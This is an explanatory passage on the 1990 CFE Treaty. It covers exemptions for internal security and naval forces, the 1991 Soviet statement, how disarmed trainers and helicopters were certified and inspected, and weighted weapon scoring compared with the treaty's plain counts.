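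The treaty does not set a number at which a practice stops being normal. A state that reports an unusually high number of exempt weapons in three or more successive annual exchanges must explain why in the Joint Consultative Group if another party asks. The American analysis uses a state's practice before 19 November 1990 as the standard, which is hard to apply to states such as Ukraine that were not yet independent.

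The export exception caused trouble almost at once. In corrections submitted within 90 days of their first declarations, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria sharply increased the amount of equipment they planned to export. Czechoslovakia intended to sell some 5,560 items, including about 300 T-72 tanks for Syria, and Bulgaria some 1,326. Weapons awaiting export did not count toward a state's holdings, so each one could reduce by one the number the state had to destroy. The United States and other parties questioned whether exports on this scale were normal for the two countries.

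### Internal security forces

Only the internal security exception depends directly on the kind of organization that holds the equipment. It applies to organizations "designed and structured to perform in peacetime internal security functions", such as border guards and interior ministry troops. These forces use light armored vehicles for patrols and riot control, and the parties did not want a treaty meant to prevent invasions to limit ordinary policing.

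The exemption covers multi-purpose attack helicopters and all three types of armored combat vehicle. Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and specialized attack helicopters count toward a state's limits even if a police force has them. Article XII caps the exemption for infantry fighting vehicles at 1,000 per state. If a state's interior troops had 1,400, 400 would count toward its limits.

No such cap applied to personnel carriers, heavy armament combat vehicles or multi-purpose helicopters. A state at its limit for armored combat vehicles could therefore give 500 army personnel carriers to its border guards and buy 500 new ones for the army. The main obstacle to such a swap was the rule on normal practices. Inspectors also had less access to these forces. They could visit only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the site held no treaty-limited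 equipment.

The treaty does not define an internal security function, so a reorganization could change a vehicle's status even if nobody moved it. In 1991 the Soviet Union transferred some military units from the KGB, its security service, to the Ministry of Defense. Their armored vehicles, which had been exempt, would now count toward the treaty's limits unless Moscow could show that the units were still designed for internal security.

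### The meaning of "in service"

Under Article II, equipment is not "in service" if an internal security organization holds it or if it meets one of the exceptions in Article III. The phrase still covers some equipment that never counts toward the treaty's limits, such as look-alikes and primary trainers. It seems to describe only the weapons that count, and the White House used it that way in its letter to the Senate, describing the limited weapons as those in service with the parties' conventional armed forces.

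| Equipment in the area of application | In service? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in an army regiment | Yes | Yes |
| Tank held by interior ministry troops | No | Yes |
| Personnel carrier held by interior ministry troops | No | No |
| Look-alike in an army regiment | Yes | No |
| Tank in a historical collection | No | No |

Tanks held by interior troops count under the treaty because the internal security exception does not cover them. The French VBC-90, a paramilitary vehicle in 1990, was neither in service nor counted.

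The phrase matters mainly for reporting. States had to give the locations, numbers and types of equipment in service, while separate, less detailed rules covered some equipment that was not in service.

### How naval aircraft stayed outside the count

None of the seven exceptions mentions navies. The Soviet Union nevertheless wanted to exclude its navy's land-based combat aircraft, including the 500 or so it had reassigned to the navy, arguing that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet High Command also saw these aircraft as a counterbalance to those on NATO's aircraft carriers. The treaty did not limit carrier aircraft, and its area of application covers only land.

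This was a reasonable military argument. An American carrier in the Mediterranean could launch strikes into the treaty area, but its aircraft did not count toward NATO's limits. NATO objected that a land-based Soviet naval aircraft could attack the same targets as one from the air force. If the navy's aircraft were exempt, Moscow could keep reassigning others to the navy, and a fighter's naval markings would be little evidence that it had no part in a land offensive.

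The negotiators could not settle the matter in the treaty itself. They put it in a separate political commitment, the *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990), which has these limits:

- No state will have more than 400 permanently land-based naval combat aircraft in the area of application.
- Neither group of states will have more than 430.
- Aircraft of types designed for maritime patrol do not count toward these figures.
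- No state's navy will have any permanently land-based attack helicopters in the area.

The limits on naval aircraft were in addition to the treaty's own limits. The Soviet Union could have 5,150 combat aircraft under the treaty and another 400 in its navy, about 8 percent more. If it used its full naval share, its allies could have only 30 naval aircraft among them. The Federation of American Scientists says the allowance applied in practice only to the Soviet Union, although the wording also fits the Tornado bombers that the German navy flew from land bases.

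Identical aircraft could therefore count toward different limits. The Soviet air force and navy both flew the Su-24 bomber. An air force Su-24 counted toward the 5,150, while a land-based naval one counted only toward the 400. The exclusion of maritime patrol aircraft depended instead on the type's design, so a navy could not exempt a Su-24 by sending it on patrols over the sea.

The cap was meant to address NATO's fear that Moscow could keep reassigning aircraft to the navy indefinitely. If the Soviet navy had 350 land-based combat aircraft, the air force could transfer 50 more, reaching the cap of 400, and replace them within its own limit. Any further transfer would break the declaration. Moscow could not transfer any attack helicopters to land-based naval units, because land-based naval attack helicopters were banned.

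However, the arrangement fits poorly with the treaty's text, because Article III applies to all combat aircraft in the area, with no exception for naval ones. The only explanation in the American analysis is that the declaration expresses the negotiators' intention not to count them. Unlike the treaty, the declaration is not legally binding, and it has no provisions of its own for reporting or inspecting the aircraft.

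### The dispute over naval ground forces

When the parties exchanged data on their forces on the day they signed the treaty, the other states found that the Soviet Union had used a similar argument for ground weapons. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, Moscow had left more than 6,000 items out of its count that belonged to its naval infantry, coastal defense troops, Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated its land-based nuclear missiles), civil defense units, internal security organizations and DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training.

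In its corrected data of February 1991, the Soviet Union agreed to count the DOSAAF equipment and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, but it still excluded the equipment in the table.

| Force | Tanks | Artillery | Armored combat vehicles | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense | 813 | 846 | 972 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 234 | 753 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 0 | 1,701 | 1,701 |
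| Civil defense | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| All four forces | 933 | 1,080 | 3,444 | 5,457 |

These items made up about 8 percent of Soviet tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery in the area. Excluding them would have raised the real Soviet limit for tanks from 13,150 to 14,083, more than the 13,300 that the treaty allows any one state. The Soviet Union would also have exceeded the single-state limits for armored combat vehicles and artillery.

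For the naval weapons, Moscow argued that all naval forces were outside the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The argument had some basis, because the treaty's preamble refers to the negotiating mandate, and the committee's report, as excerpted by FAS, acknowledges that this mandate did not include naval forces as such.

The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's own Eastern European allies, rejected this. Article III covers "all" the relevant weapons in the area of application and does not distinguish between the services that hold them. The United States read the treaty as requiring a state that wants to exclude a weapon to prove that an exception applies, and no exception mentions naval infantry or coastal defense. The mandate's omission of naval forces could explain why the treaty did not limit ships, but a tank on land was within the area of application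 and met the treaty's definition.

The aircraft declaration made the Soviet position harder to defend. If the treaty had already excluded everything that belonged to a navy, the parties would not have needed a separate document for naval aircraft. The declaration also covers only aircraft and helicopters, so it gave no support for exempting tanks, even if Moscow could have cited it as proof that the parties had accepted a special status for navies.

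The negotiators had agreed that naval infantry units need not accept the routine inspections required of army units. The American commentary published with the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* explains that weapons in such units, including tanks, could still count toward the ceiling.

### The statements of 14 June 1991

The dispute held up ratification for several months. The United States and the Soviet Union looked for a practical solution that would let both keep their legal positions. On 14 June 1991, at an extraordinary conference in Vienna, the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement outside the treaty. The other 21 signatories accepted it in identical statements, which were also binding.

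The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) capped the weapons of the coastal defense troops, naval infantry and Strategic Rocket Forces at their existing levels. It also required Moscow to subtract the weapons of the coastal defense troops and naval infantry from the national limits for its other forces. These two forces had 933 tanks, so the rest of the Soviet military could have 12,217 of the 13,150 allowed. If the two forces gave up 100 tanks, the army could add 100.

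The Soviet Union had to reduce its holdings by a further 3,738 items, the number these two forces had at signature. It would turn 753 MT-LBs into look-alikes and destroy the other 2,985 items or, for tanks and armored combat vehicles, convert them to civilian use. It had to eliminate only half of the 2,985 inside the treaty area. It could move the other half beyond the Urals, but had to destroy or convert an equal number of weapons there.

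Half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and the American lawyers pointed out that the text literally required eliminating half a tank. The Soviet negotiators called that "absurd" and agreed to eliminate 467 tanks inside the area.

This was a concession to Moscow, since the treaty did not normally allow a state to move excess weapons away instead of destroying them. It also made verification harder, because other states had no right to send inspectors beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union had to leave "sufficient visible evidence" of the work there, which other states could observe with satellites.

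The statement kept the Strategic Rocket Forces' 1,701 vehicles outside the ceilings by applying the treaty's exception for internal security forces, on condition that all the vehicles were personnel carriers and that the rocket forces had no other weapons of the limited kinds. The exception fits awkwardly because it applies to organizations designed for internal security, whereas the rocket forces existed to launch nuclear missiles. The American commentary justifies its use by the internal security function of the vehicles themselves, which presumably guarded missile sites and convoys.

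For future disputes, Section VI of the statement provided that all land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty, the statement or the declaration on naval aircraft provided otherwise. The 18 civil defense vehicles had to count because none of these documents exempted them. Moscow could no longer remove a tank from the count by transferring it to another organization and claiming that the organization was outside the treaty.

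The drafters avoided saying who had been right about whether Article III covered the naval weapons. The statement refers to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" instead of using the treaty's usual phrase, equipment "limited by the Treaty". The British minister Douglas Hogg was similarly careful when he told Parliament that the Soviet Union would comply with the limits "in practice" (Hansard, 1991).

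The American senators Joseph Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms wanted more, and had proposed that the Senate approve the treaty on condition that Moscow accept the majority's reading of Article III. The condition would have produced a clearer legal result, but it might have delayed the treaty further if the Soviet Union had refused.

### What a change of owner could achieve

The Soviet Union won an exemption for naval aircraft, while most of the disputed ground equipment ended up under the ceilings. Timing probably helps explain the difference. The parties settled the aircraft question before signature, when Moscow could still refuse to sign. By the time the ground dispute began, Moscow had signed a text with a broad counting rule, and 21 other governments could withhold ratification. The Soviet case was also stronger for aircraft, because NATO's carriers gave the alliance an advantage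 that the treaty did not limit.

The two outcomes and the internal security exception gave states very different incentives to reassign weapons. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the Soviet Union is already at its limit and wants to transfer 100 weapons so that it can replace them in the army or air force.

| Transfer | Replacements it could add | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks to the naval infantry | 0 | Naval tanks use up the same national limit |
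| 100 bombers to a navy with 350 land-based combat aircraft | 50 | The navy can take only 50 more |
| 100 infantry fighting vehicles to interior troops with 950 | 50 | Only the first 1,000 are exempt |
| 100 personnel carriers to interior troops | 100 | No cap, if the transfer is consistent with normal practices |

Exempting weapons because of who held them weakened the treaty least when the parties also capped how many that holder could have. NATO had good reason to fear that reassigned aircraft would escape the treaty, but the cap of 400 kept the number of exempt aircraft small and predictable. The exemption for personnel carriers had no cap and could therefore cover more equipment, though these vehicles were less useful in an offensive than bombers or tanks.

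The 1991 settlement also assumed that one government controlled both the army and the navy and could reduce one to make room for the other. That changed when the Soviet Union broke up. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces* reports that Ukrainian officials said they could not eliminate the weapons on Ukrainian territory that belonged to Russia's coastal defense division and marine brigade in Crimea.

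## Certifying and inspecting changed aircraft and helicopters

A state that disarmed a trainer aircraft, or took the missile equipment off a multi-purpose attack helicopter, had to certify the result before it could stop counting the trainer or helicopter. It had to announce the certification, admit any inspectors who came, report completion and then wait 30 days for objections. Section IX of the *Protocol on Inspection* sets out the inspectors' rights for both trainers and helicopters.

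### The timetable for one trainer

Suppose an air force wants to remove its first MiG-21U trainer from the count. The dates below are hypothetical but fit the treaty's time limits.

| Day | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The owner sends the other parties a block diagram of the weapon systems, a list of parts to remove, and before-and-after photographs | At least 42 days before work starts on the first aircraft of a model |
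| 42 | Mechanics begin disarming the aircraft | None |
| 50 | The owner announces the certification | At least 15 days ahead |
| 61 | Another state announces that it is sending inspectors | At least 96 hours before they arrive |
| 65–66 | The owner certifies the aircraft, and inspectors examine it | Inspectors may stay up to two days |
| 73 | The owner reports that the certification is complete | Within seven days |
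| 103 | The period for objections ends | 30 days after the other parties receive the report |

The 42-day wait applies only to the first aircraft of each model. For the next MiG-21U, it would take 53 days on this timetable to get from announcement to the end of the objection period, or 46 if the owner reported completion immediately.

The announcement on day 50 must include the site, the dates, the number and type of aircraft, and each aircraft's serial number, original unit, and receiving unit. Other states can therefore look for a specific aircraft at its new base years later.

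Certification had to take place inside the area of application, at what the treaty calls a certification site. States in the same group could share one. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, the negotiators chose the term so that states would not have to declare them as reduction sites, where they destroyed other weapons. A state could use no more than ten reduction sites at a time, so the separate term presumably let an air force certify aircraft at an ordinary base without counting it toward that limit.

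### Who could come

Any party could inspect a certification. The owner could not refuse, and the inspection did not count toward the quotas that limited routine inspections. In each of the three main years of reductions, a state had to accept a number of routine inspections equal to only 10 percent of its "objects of verification", mostly units and sites with treaty-limited equipment. If certifications had counted toward this quota, a state that inspected trainer aircraft would have lost a chance to inspect a tank regiment.

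Inspectors had to give 96 hours' notice for a certification, compared with 36 hours for a routine inspection. Surprise mattered less at a certification because the owner had chosen the time and place.

A team had up to nine members, who could split into three groups. They could come from several countries, but each had to be on a list of inspectors that the other parties had reviewed. A list could have up to 400 names, and any party could have a name removed. The owner did not have to accept more than one team at a site at a time. If a certification lasted only two days and one team stayed both days, other interested states would have had to join that team or miss the event.

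### Inside the aircraft

The owner had to let inspectors enter the cockpit and the rest of the interior and check the manufacturer's serial number. If inspectors asked, the escorts had to take off any access panel covering a place where mechanics had removed parts or wiring.

The inspectors used the photographs from day 0 to learn what to expect. If one showed a weapon-control unit behind a particular panel and another showed the same space empty, the inspectors could have the panel opened and compare the space with the photographs.

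However, the right to open panels covered only places from which the owner had removed parts, so inspectors had no clear right to open a panel over a part that the owner had left off its list. The wording also fit poorly with aircraft that needed only certification, because nobody had removed anything from them. Photographs of an armed version would have shown inspectors where the weapon parts would normally be, but on a literal reading the owner could still have refused to open the panels there.

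At a helicopter certification, inspectors could also ask the owner to switch on any component of a weapon system while they watched. A converted helicopter could still have guns and unguided rockets, so this test might have helped show whether a remaining sight or control panel also worked with missiles. The owner could refuse, and inspectors then had to judge from what they could see. Inspectors had no similar right to ask for this test on trainers, which should have had no weapon systems left.

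Visual inspection suited aircraft of the 1960s and 1970s, whose missile systems consisted largely of separate boxes and cables. In a newer helicopter, the same computer and sight may serve both guns and missiles, so inspectors might not be able to tell from looking behind an open panel whether it can still fire missiles.

The owner could cover sensitive equipment during the visit, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary, adds that this must not conflict with the rest of the treaty. An air force could therefore cover a secret radio, but presumably not the empty space where a missile control unit had been.

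As with look-alikes, inspectors could take measurements to settle a doubt. They could also photograph an unresolved problem, unless the escorts had designated the place as sensitive and refused permission.

The team had to write its report before leaving the site. The report listed the dates of the visit, the number and type of aircraft, any serial numbers the inspectors had recorded, and any unresolved questions, with photographs. The escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign. Both states kept a copy, and either could send it to other parties. The report normally also went to the Joint Consultative Group.

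### Checking the result but not the work

Inspectors had no right to watch mechanics disarm a trainer or convert a helicopter. The American commentary explains that other states could only confirm afterward that the owner had carried out the process properly. The FAS excerpt from the Senate committee's report is less precise and gives a different impression, because it says that states had to permit verification of their reclassification "processes".

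The rules for destruction gave inspectors more rights. They could stay at a reduction site for the whole announced period, watch the work, and put their own marks on weapons beforehand so that they could recognize the pieces later.

| | Certification | Destruction | Routine inspection of a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before arrival | 96 hours | 96 hours | 36 hours |
| Could the host refuse? | No | No | No |
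| Did it use a quota? | No | No | Yes |
| Longest stay at the site | Two days | The announced period plus three days | 48 hours |
| Could inspectors watch the alteration or destruction? | No | Yes | Not applicable |

In practice, the difference was smaller. *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty* (Harahan and Kuhn, 1996), a history of the US agency that carried out American inspections, describes how teams usually monitored destruction. A team arrived at the start, recorded serial numbers or marked the equipment, and perhaps watched the destruction of one or two items. It then left, and inspectors returned at the end to check the remains. Staying throughout was impractical and expensive, and inspectors cared mainly about the result.

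A certification inspection resembled the final visit. Inspectors could not see the aircraft before the work began, although the owner's photographs and list of serial numbers partly made up for this. They also had no right to see what happened to the removed parts, so a team could confirm that a helicopter no longer contained a set of missile controls without learning whether the controls had been scrapped or stored nearby.

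### Thirty days for objections

Certification could take effect even if no inspectors came. Otherwise, a state could have kept another state's aircraft in the count by not sending inspectors.

After receiving the report of completion, each of the other parties had 30 days to announce that it saw an "ambiguity" in the certification. If one did, the change was not complete until the parties resolved the matter. The rule for trainers, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is almost identical to the helicopter rule in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters*.

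A state could object without inspecting the aircraft. Neither protocol requires it to provide evidence or sets a deadline for resolving the dispute. The American analysis of the helicopter rules acknowledges that one state could delay or even prevent a certification by raising an ambiguity and refusing to resolve it. The owner could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, but the group decided by consensus, so the objecting state could block a decision there too.

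Suppose a state has 900 combat aircraft and a maximum level of 850. It certifies 60 trainers as unarmed to bring its count down to 840. If another state objects to 20 of the certifications, the count is 860, ten over the limit. The owner might satisfy the objector by reopening the aircraft or removing another part. If that failed, it would have to eliminate ten other aircraft or exceed its limit. In the meantime, the 20 disputed trainers would count toward the limit even though they could no longer fight, leaving less room for fighters.

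A late objection could be especially awkward for trainers because of their 40-month deadline. If an aircraft was certified in the last week, an objection could come after the deadline had passed. The protocol has no rule on whether the owner could then correct the problem and certify the aircraft again, so a careful owner would have finished at least a month early.

The texts also leave some doubt about when an aircraft left the count. Under the protocols, the process is complete when the owner has followed all the certification procedures, provided nobody objects within 30 days. If nobody objected, this could mean the change took effect from the date the owner reported completion. The American commentary on the inspection rules instead treats the process as complete only at the end of the 30 days.

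The power to object had some justification, because inspectors saw only the finished aircraft and might not be present for many certifications. The objection period let every party study the paperwork and question a suspicious case before the aircraft left the count. But the power was uneven for trainers, because all seven eligible models came from the Eastern group. A NATO member could obstruct a certification without fear of retaliation against its own trainers. With helicopters, both groups could use the procedure, so either could retaliate.

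Obstruction does not seem to have become a major problem. Harahan and Kuhn list the main disputes at the treaty's first review conference in May 1996: Russian equipment east of the Urals, the flank limits, transfers among the Soviet successor states, and updating the lists of weapon types. Certification is not among them, but this is only indirect evidence, since the parties could have settled smaller disputes quietly in Vienna.

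### Internal inspections at ordinary bases

Certification showed what an aircraft lacked on a single day. To check that it stayed that way, inspectors could look inside it again during a routine inspection, or during a challenge inspection of an area the host had not declared. They could enter the cockpit and ask for the same panels to be opened. As at certification, they could ask to see a helicopter's weapon components switched on, but the host could refuse.

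This access was unusual. Inspectors could usually examine equipment only closely enough to confirm its number and type. For example, they could not demand access to an F-16 to check whether it was an A or a C model, because the treaty's list did not distinguish between them.

The right to look inside helicopters covered more than converted machines. Under Section VI, paragraph 30, inspectors could look inside any declared support helicopter of a type that was, or had ever been, on the multi-purpose attack list. A Mi-8 that had never carried missiles was therefore open to inspection. Inspectors could also look inside the Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters exempt from the ceiling, to confirm that they still had the equipment that justified the exemption. Paragraph 31 contains the corresponding rule for reclassified trainers.

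Inspectors could also compare the reported numbers of unarmed trainers and support helicopters with what they found at a base. During the opening briefing, escorts had to explain any difference in the number of combat helicopters, which include support helicopters, and say where any missing ones temporarily were. If more than 15 percent were away, the team could also inspect that location. As with look-alikes, escorts had to give the number of unarmed trainers but did not have to explain why any were missing.

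Inspectors could inspect aircraft in hardened shelters. They could look inside a shelter but needed the escorts' permission to enter. If the escorts refused, they had to bring the aircraft outside when the inspectors asked.

### How likely inspectors were to catch a refit

An army that secretly reinstalled missile equipment risked being caught in a later inspection. Harahan and Kuhn calculate that a routine inspection could begin as little as 44 hours after the first notice: 36 hours before arrival, one hour at the point of entry, six hours to prepare the site and one hour for the briefing. They conclude this left very little time to move or hide large amounts of equipment.

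Advance notice of an inspection might have given a country enough time to hide the refit of a few helicopters. Inspectors named the base only after they arrived in the country, but their notice identified the point of entry, which narrowed down the bases they might visit. Mechanics could have started removing launch rails as soon as the notice came and continued until the team reached the base. Removing all the wiring and making the panels look undisturbed would have been harder.

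After the reduction period and the checks that followed it, each state had to accept routine inspections equal to 15 percent of its objects of verification a year, so many bases received no visit in a given year. If other states used the full quota and chose at random, a particular unit had a 56 percent chance of at least one visit in five years. The chance would have been higher at a base that had attracted suspicion.

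A more serious gap could arise if a state moved all its changed aircraft away from its treaty-limited equipment. The treaty's definition of a military airfield covers a base from which at least six unarmed trainers regularly fly. But an airfield is an object of verification, open to routine inspection, only if treaty-limited equipment is regularly present. Read literally, these rules would leave an airfield with only unarmed trainers open only to challenge inspections.

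The owner could refuse a challenge inspection by giving a reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited equipment. That assurance would be false if mechanics had rearmed the trainers, but the refusal would keep inspectors from finding out.

Neither protocol sets a penalty for refitting a certified aircraft. Inspectors would record their findings, and the parties would have to handle them as a compliance question. For helicopters, the serial number stamped into the airframe would make the findings hard to dispute. The rules for trainers do not require a stamped number, although inspectors could check the manufacturer's number.

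All these later checks depended on continued access, which Russia ended in December 2007.

### What records show

Little is publicly known about where certification inspections took place or how many there were. The parties announced at the 1996 review conference that they had carried out more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds and reduced more than 58,000 items. The inspection total does not separate certifications from visits to bases or reduction sites.

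The treaty's confidentiality rule helps explain the lack of detail. Nobody could publish information from an inspection without the inspecting state's consent. According to the American commentary, the rule was meant to let inspecting states share their results freely with other parties, especially within NATO, though it may seem strange not to give the choice to the state whose aircraft were inspected.

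The governments had much better information. NATO kept inspection reports and national data in a database called VERITY, and in November 1993 it offered access to the 14 Eastern parties. All except Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted. NATO countries also invited Eastern inspectors to join their teams. According to Harahan and Kuhn, 83 of these mixed teams carried out inspections in Eastern Europe between the start of 1993 and June 1994. The figure covers several kinds of inspection, so it does not show how many teams looked inside a trainer or a helicopter.

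The best record of how many aircraft left the treaty count would be the completion notices that states sent one another, which give the serial number of every certified aircraft. Even a complete tally of certification inspections would not show this, because one team might examine a single helicopter or many trainers, and the owner could certify other aircraft without an inspection.

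## Counting weapons without weighing their quality

Certification can remove a trainer or a helicopter from the count under the CFE Treaty, but every item that remains counts as one within its category. A Soviet T-55, a 1950s design, uses as much of a state's tank allowance as an American M1A1 with thermal sights and much better armor. The preamble of the *CFE Treaty* (1990) likewise gives the totals for both groups as plain numbers, with no adjustment for age or performance.

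The limits within the armored combat vehicle ceiling were a crude exception, since they capped the better-armed vehicles more tightly than personnel carriers.

### Weighted scores

Analysts on both sides had already looked for ways to compare unequal weapons. According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), a US Army agency developed a scoring method in the early 1970s. A Soviet military article that the CIA (1976) translated proposes "coefficients of commensurability" to account for differences in equipment quality.

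The Congressional Budget Office (1990), which provides the US Congress with budget analysis, used the Army's method to study the treaty while the negotiations were still going on. The method has four steps:

1. Compare each weapon with a standard weapon of the same kind. The standard tank, the M60A1, scores 1.00. The M60A3 scores 1.11 and the M1A1 scores 1.34.
2. Give each kind of weapon a weight for its contribution to the unit's mission. A tank has a weight of 94 in defensive operations in Europe, and a rifle about 4.
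3. Multiply the number of weapons by their score and their weight, then add up the results for the whole unit.
4. Divide the total by 130,458, the score of a standard US armored division. The result is the unit's strength in "armored division equivalents".

The example below applies the office's figures to two hypothetical forces with equal numbers of weapons.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
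| Tanks | 300 M1A1 | 300 M60A1 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 AH-64 Apache | 40 AH-1S Cobra |
| Tank score | 300 × 1.34 × 94 = 37,788 | 300 × 1.00 × 94 = 28,200 |
| Helicopter score | 40 × 1.77 × 109 = 7,717 | 40 × 1.00 × 109 = 4,360 |
| Total score | 45,505 | 32,560 |
| Armored division equivalents | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Under the treaty, each force has 300 tanks and 40 attack helicopters. By score, Force A is 40 percent stronger.

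The office's sample division scores 0.94 armored division equivalents, and almost a third of that comes from weapons the treaty does not limit, mainly antitank missiles and small arms. Plain counts therefore miss both the differences in quality within the treaty's five categories and a good part of the weaponry an army fights with.

### What the scores showed

The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (January 1990) put the Warsaw Pact's lead in aircraft, before any American reinforcement, at 1.9 to 1 by number but only 1.6 to 1 by score. The aircraft scores came from a separate model that rates speed, range, payload and maneuverability against an American F-4B fighter, then adjusts for electronics, weapons and age.

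These ratios imply that the average NATO aircraft scored about 17 percent higher than the average Eastern one. If the treaty had allowed NATO 6,800 aircraft and the Eastern group enough to match their total score, the Eastern ceiling would have been about 7,980. The Eastern group would then have had to remove about 400 of the aircraft it declared at signature instead of 1,572. This assumes that the declared aircraft were of the same average quality as those in the study. Because the office rounded its ratio, the true number of removals could be anywhere from about 130 to 630.

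Equal numbers therefore favored the side with better aircraft. The office's September study estimated that, under NATO's proposal at the time, NATO would lead the Warsaw Pact by 31 percent in number of aircraft and by 40 percent in score once American reinforcements arrived.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Consequences of the CFE Treaty* (1991) updated the analysis of ground forces to match the signed treaty. Its ratios cover central Europe after 90 days of mobilization.

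| Situation | Forces compared | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Warsaw Pact to NATO | 1.5 to 1 |
| After unilateral Eastern cuts and German unification | Warsaw Pact to NATO | 1.2 to 1 |
| After the Warsaw Pact's breakup, before treaty reductions | Soviet Union to NATO | 1.0 to 1 |
| After treaty reductions | Soviet Union to NATO | 0.6 to 1 |

The drop from 1.0 to 0.6 shows how much the office expected the treaty to achieve even though it counted every tank the same. But the final ratio reflects more than quality, because it leaves out the Soviet Union's former allies and includes American units that would have come from outside the treaty area. The office described the ratios as only a rough guide.

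### The case for plain counts

The M60A3's score of 1.11 reflects its better fire control system and power train, neither of which an inspector can see from outside the tank. Under the type rule, such differences do not affect the count. If each version had been given its own score, inspectors would have had to look inside tanks, and armies would have had to reveal details they preferred to keep secret.

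The parties would also have had to agree on the scores. The US Army had set the weights for each kind of weapon by pooling its experts' opinions. The Congressional Budget Office had to use scores from 1979 because the Defense Department had classified its later assessments or used other methods for them. Soviet negotiators could hardly have accepted an American scale they were not allowed to see, and NATO would have objected to a secret Soviet scale for the same reason. According to the Dupuy Institute, the US government gradually stopped using the Army's method officially because it was so subjective.

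*Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) proposes a weighted system for future treaties and shows how far experts could differ over scores. One analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. Under a ceiling of 100,000 points, Russia could have 952 of these tanks on the first estimate but only 800 on the second. Counting tanks also involves disputes, such as those over unladen weight, but these concern whether a vehicle belongs in the category, while a dispute over scores could affect every vehicle in it.

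Scores also depend on the situation. The Army's method gives weapons different weights in attack and defense, so the negotiators would have had to decide which kind of war they were trying to prevent. The aircraft model lowers a plane's score each year. A treaty using that model could have let a state buy new aircraft every year just because its old ones were aging.

Even with agreed scores, the total would have been an incomplete measure of strength. The Congressional Budget Office says its methods ignore factors such as training, supply, terrain and strategy. The Army's method also assumes that the thousandth tank adds as much as the first.

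### Scrapping the oldest weapons first

Plain counts let a state cut its weapons by a larger share than its strength. It can scrap its worst weapons, improve the ones it keeps and later replace them with better models. The table illustrates this with the Army's tank scores for a hypothetical state that must cut its tanks from 1,000 to 800.

| Stage | Tanks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: 500 M60A1 and 500 M1A1 | 1,000 | 1,170 |
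| After scrapping 200 M60A1 | 800 | 970 |
| After upgrading the other 300 M60A1 to M60A3 | 800 | 1,003 |
| After replacing those 300 with M1A1 | 800 | 1,072 |

The state ends up with 20 percent fewer tanks, but its score is only 8 percent lower. Because the treaty does not limit new sights, ammunition, engines or electronics, further upgrades could eventually raise the score above its starting point. Lippert considers the M1A1's better sights, targeting system and armor decisive against the T-72 in the 1991 Gulf War, yet the treaty would count an M1A1 and a T-72 as one tank each.

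The United States had to remove 1,898 tanks, 375 armored combat vehicles and 109 artillery pieces from its holdings in Europe. It could give them to allies, who would destroy older equipment of their own to stay within their limits. NATO's members planned to make their reductions through such transfers, which officials called "cascading". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that, with the planned transfers, the United States would not have to destroy anything.

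By August 1994, the alliance had transferred 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armored combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. Most of the tanks were American, and the rest came from Germany and the Netherlands. The United States also paid for the destruction of 632 surplus M-47 tanks, an early-1950s design, at Buccino, Italy. NATO thus reduced its total number of weapons while giving several of its armies newer ones.

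The evidence is less direct for the Eastern states, which apparently had no plans in 1991 to transfer weapons to one another in the same way. In its September study, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that air forces would eliminate their oldest or least capable aircraft first. It assumed that, of its interceptors based outside central Europe, the Soviet Union would eliminate all 410 Su-15s and keep all 255 of the modern Su-27s. Russia did retire its Su-15s, though it might have done so without a treaty.

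A reduction still limits an army that scraps its oldest weapons first, because with fewer tanks it can equip fewer units and has fewer replacements for its losses. Old ground weapons can also be useful. In 2023, Russia took T-54 and T-55 tanks out of storage for its war in Ukraine. Lippert argues that an old personnel carrier can still carry troops, whereas an outdated aircraft is of little use against modern fighters and air defenses. If he is right, plain counts are more misleading for aircraft than for ground vehicles.

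The treaty made modernization easier to follow. The Senate committee expected its inspections and data exchanges to show how quickly each army was modernizing. Other governments could respond by upgrading their own equipment, but they could not use the treaty to stop another country's upgrades.

### A weighted treaty

Lippert's alternative starts from a single infantry soldier, who counts as one point. Every other item gets points for its contribution in battle. An unarmed Humvee, a light military vehicle, might be worth five. His formula for a state or alliance is:

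T = E × (100 + Em − Es) / 100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps) / 100

T is the total score, E the points for all equipment and P the number of personnel. The other terms are percentages. Em and Pm add points for strengths such as good maintenance or high morale, while Es and Ps subtract points for weaknesses.

Suppose an army has 60,000 equipment points and 40,000 soldiers, for an unadjusted score of 100,000. If better maintenance then justifies an Em of 10, the score rises to 106,000 even though the army has acquired no weapons. Under a treaty limit of 100,000, it would have to give up about 5,450 equipment points, or between 44 and 52 T-14s on the two estimates above. It would be hard to persuade a government to scrap tanks on the grounds that its mechanics had improved, and inspectors have no reliable way to measure morale.

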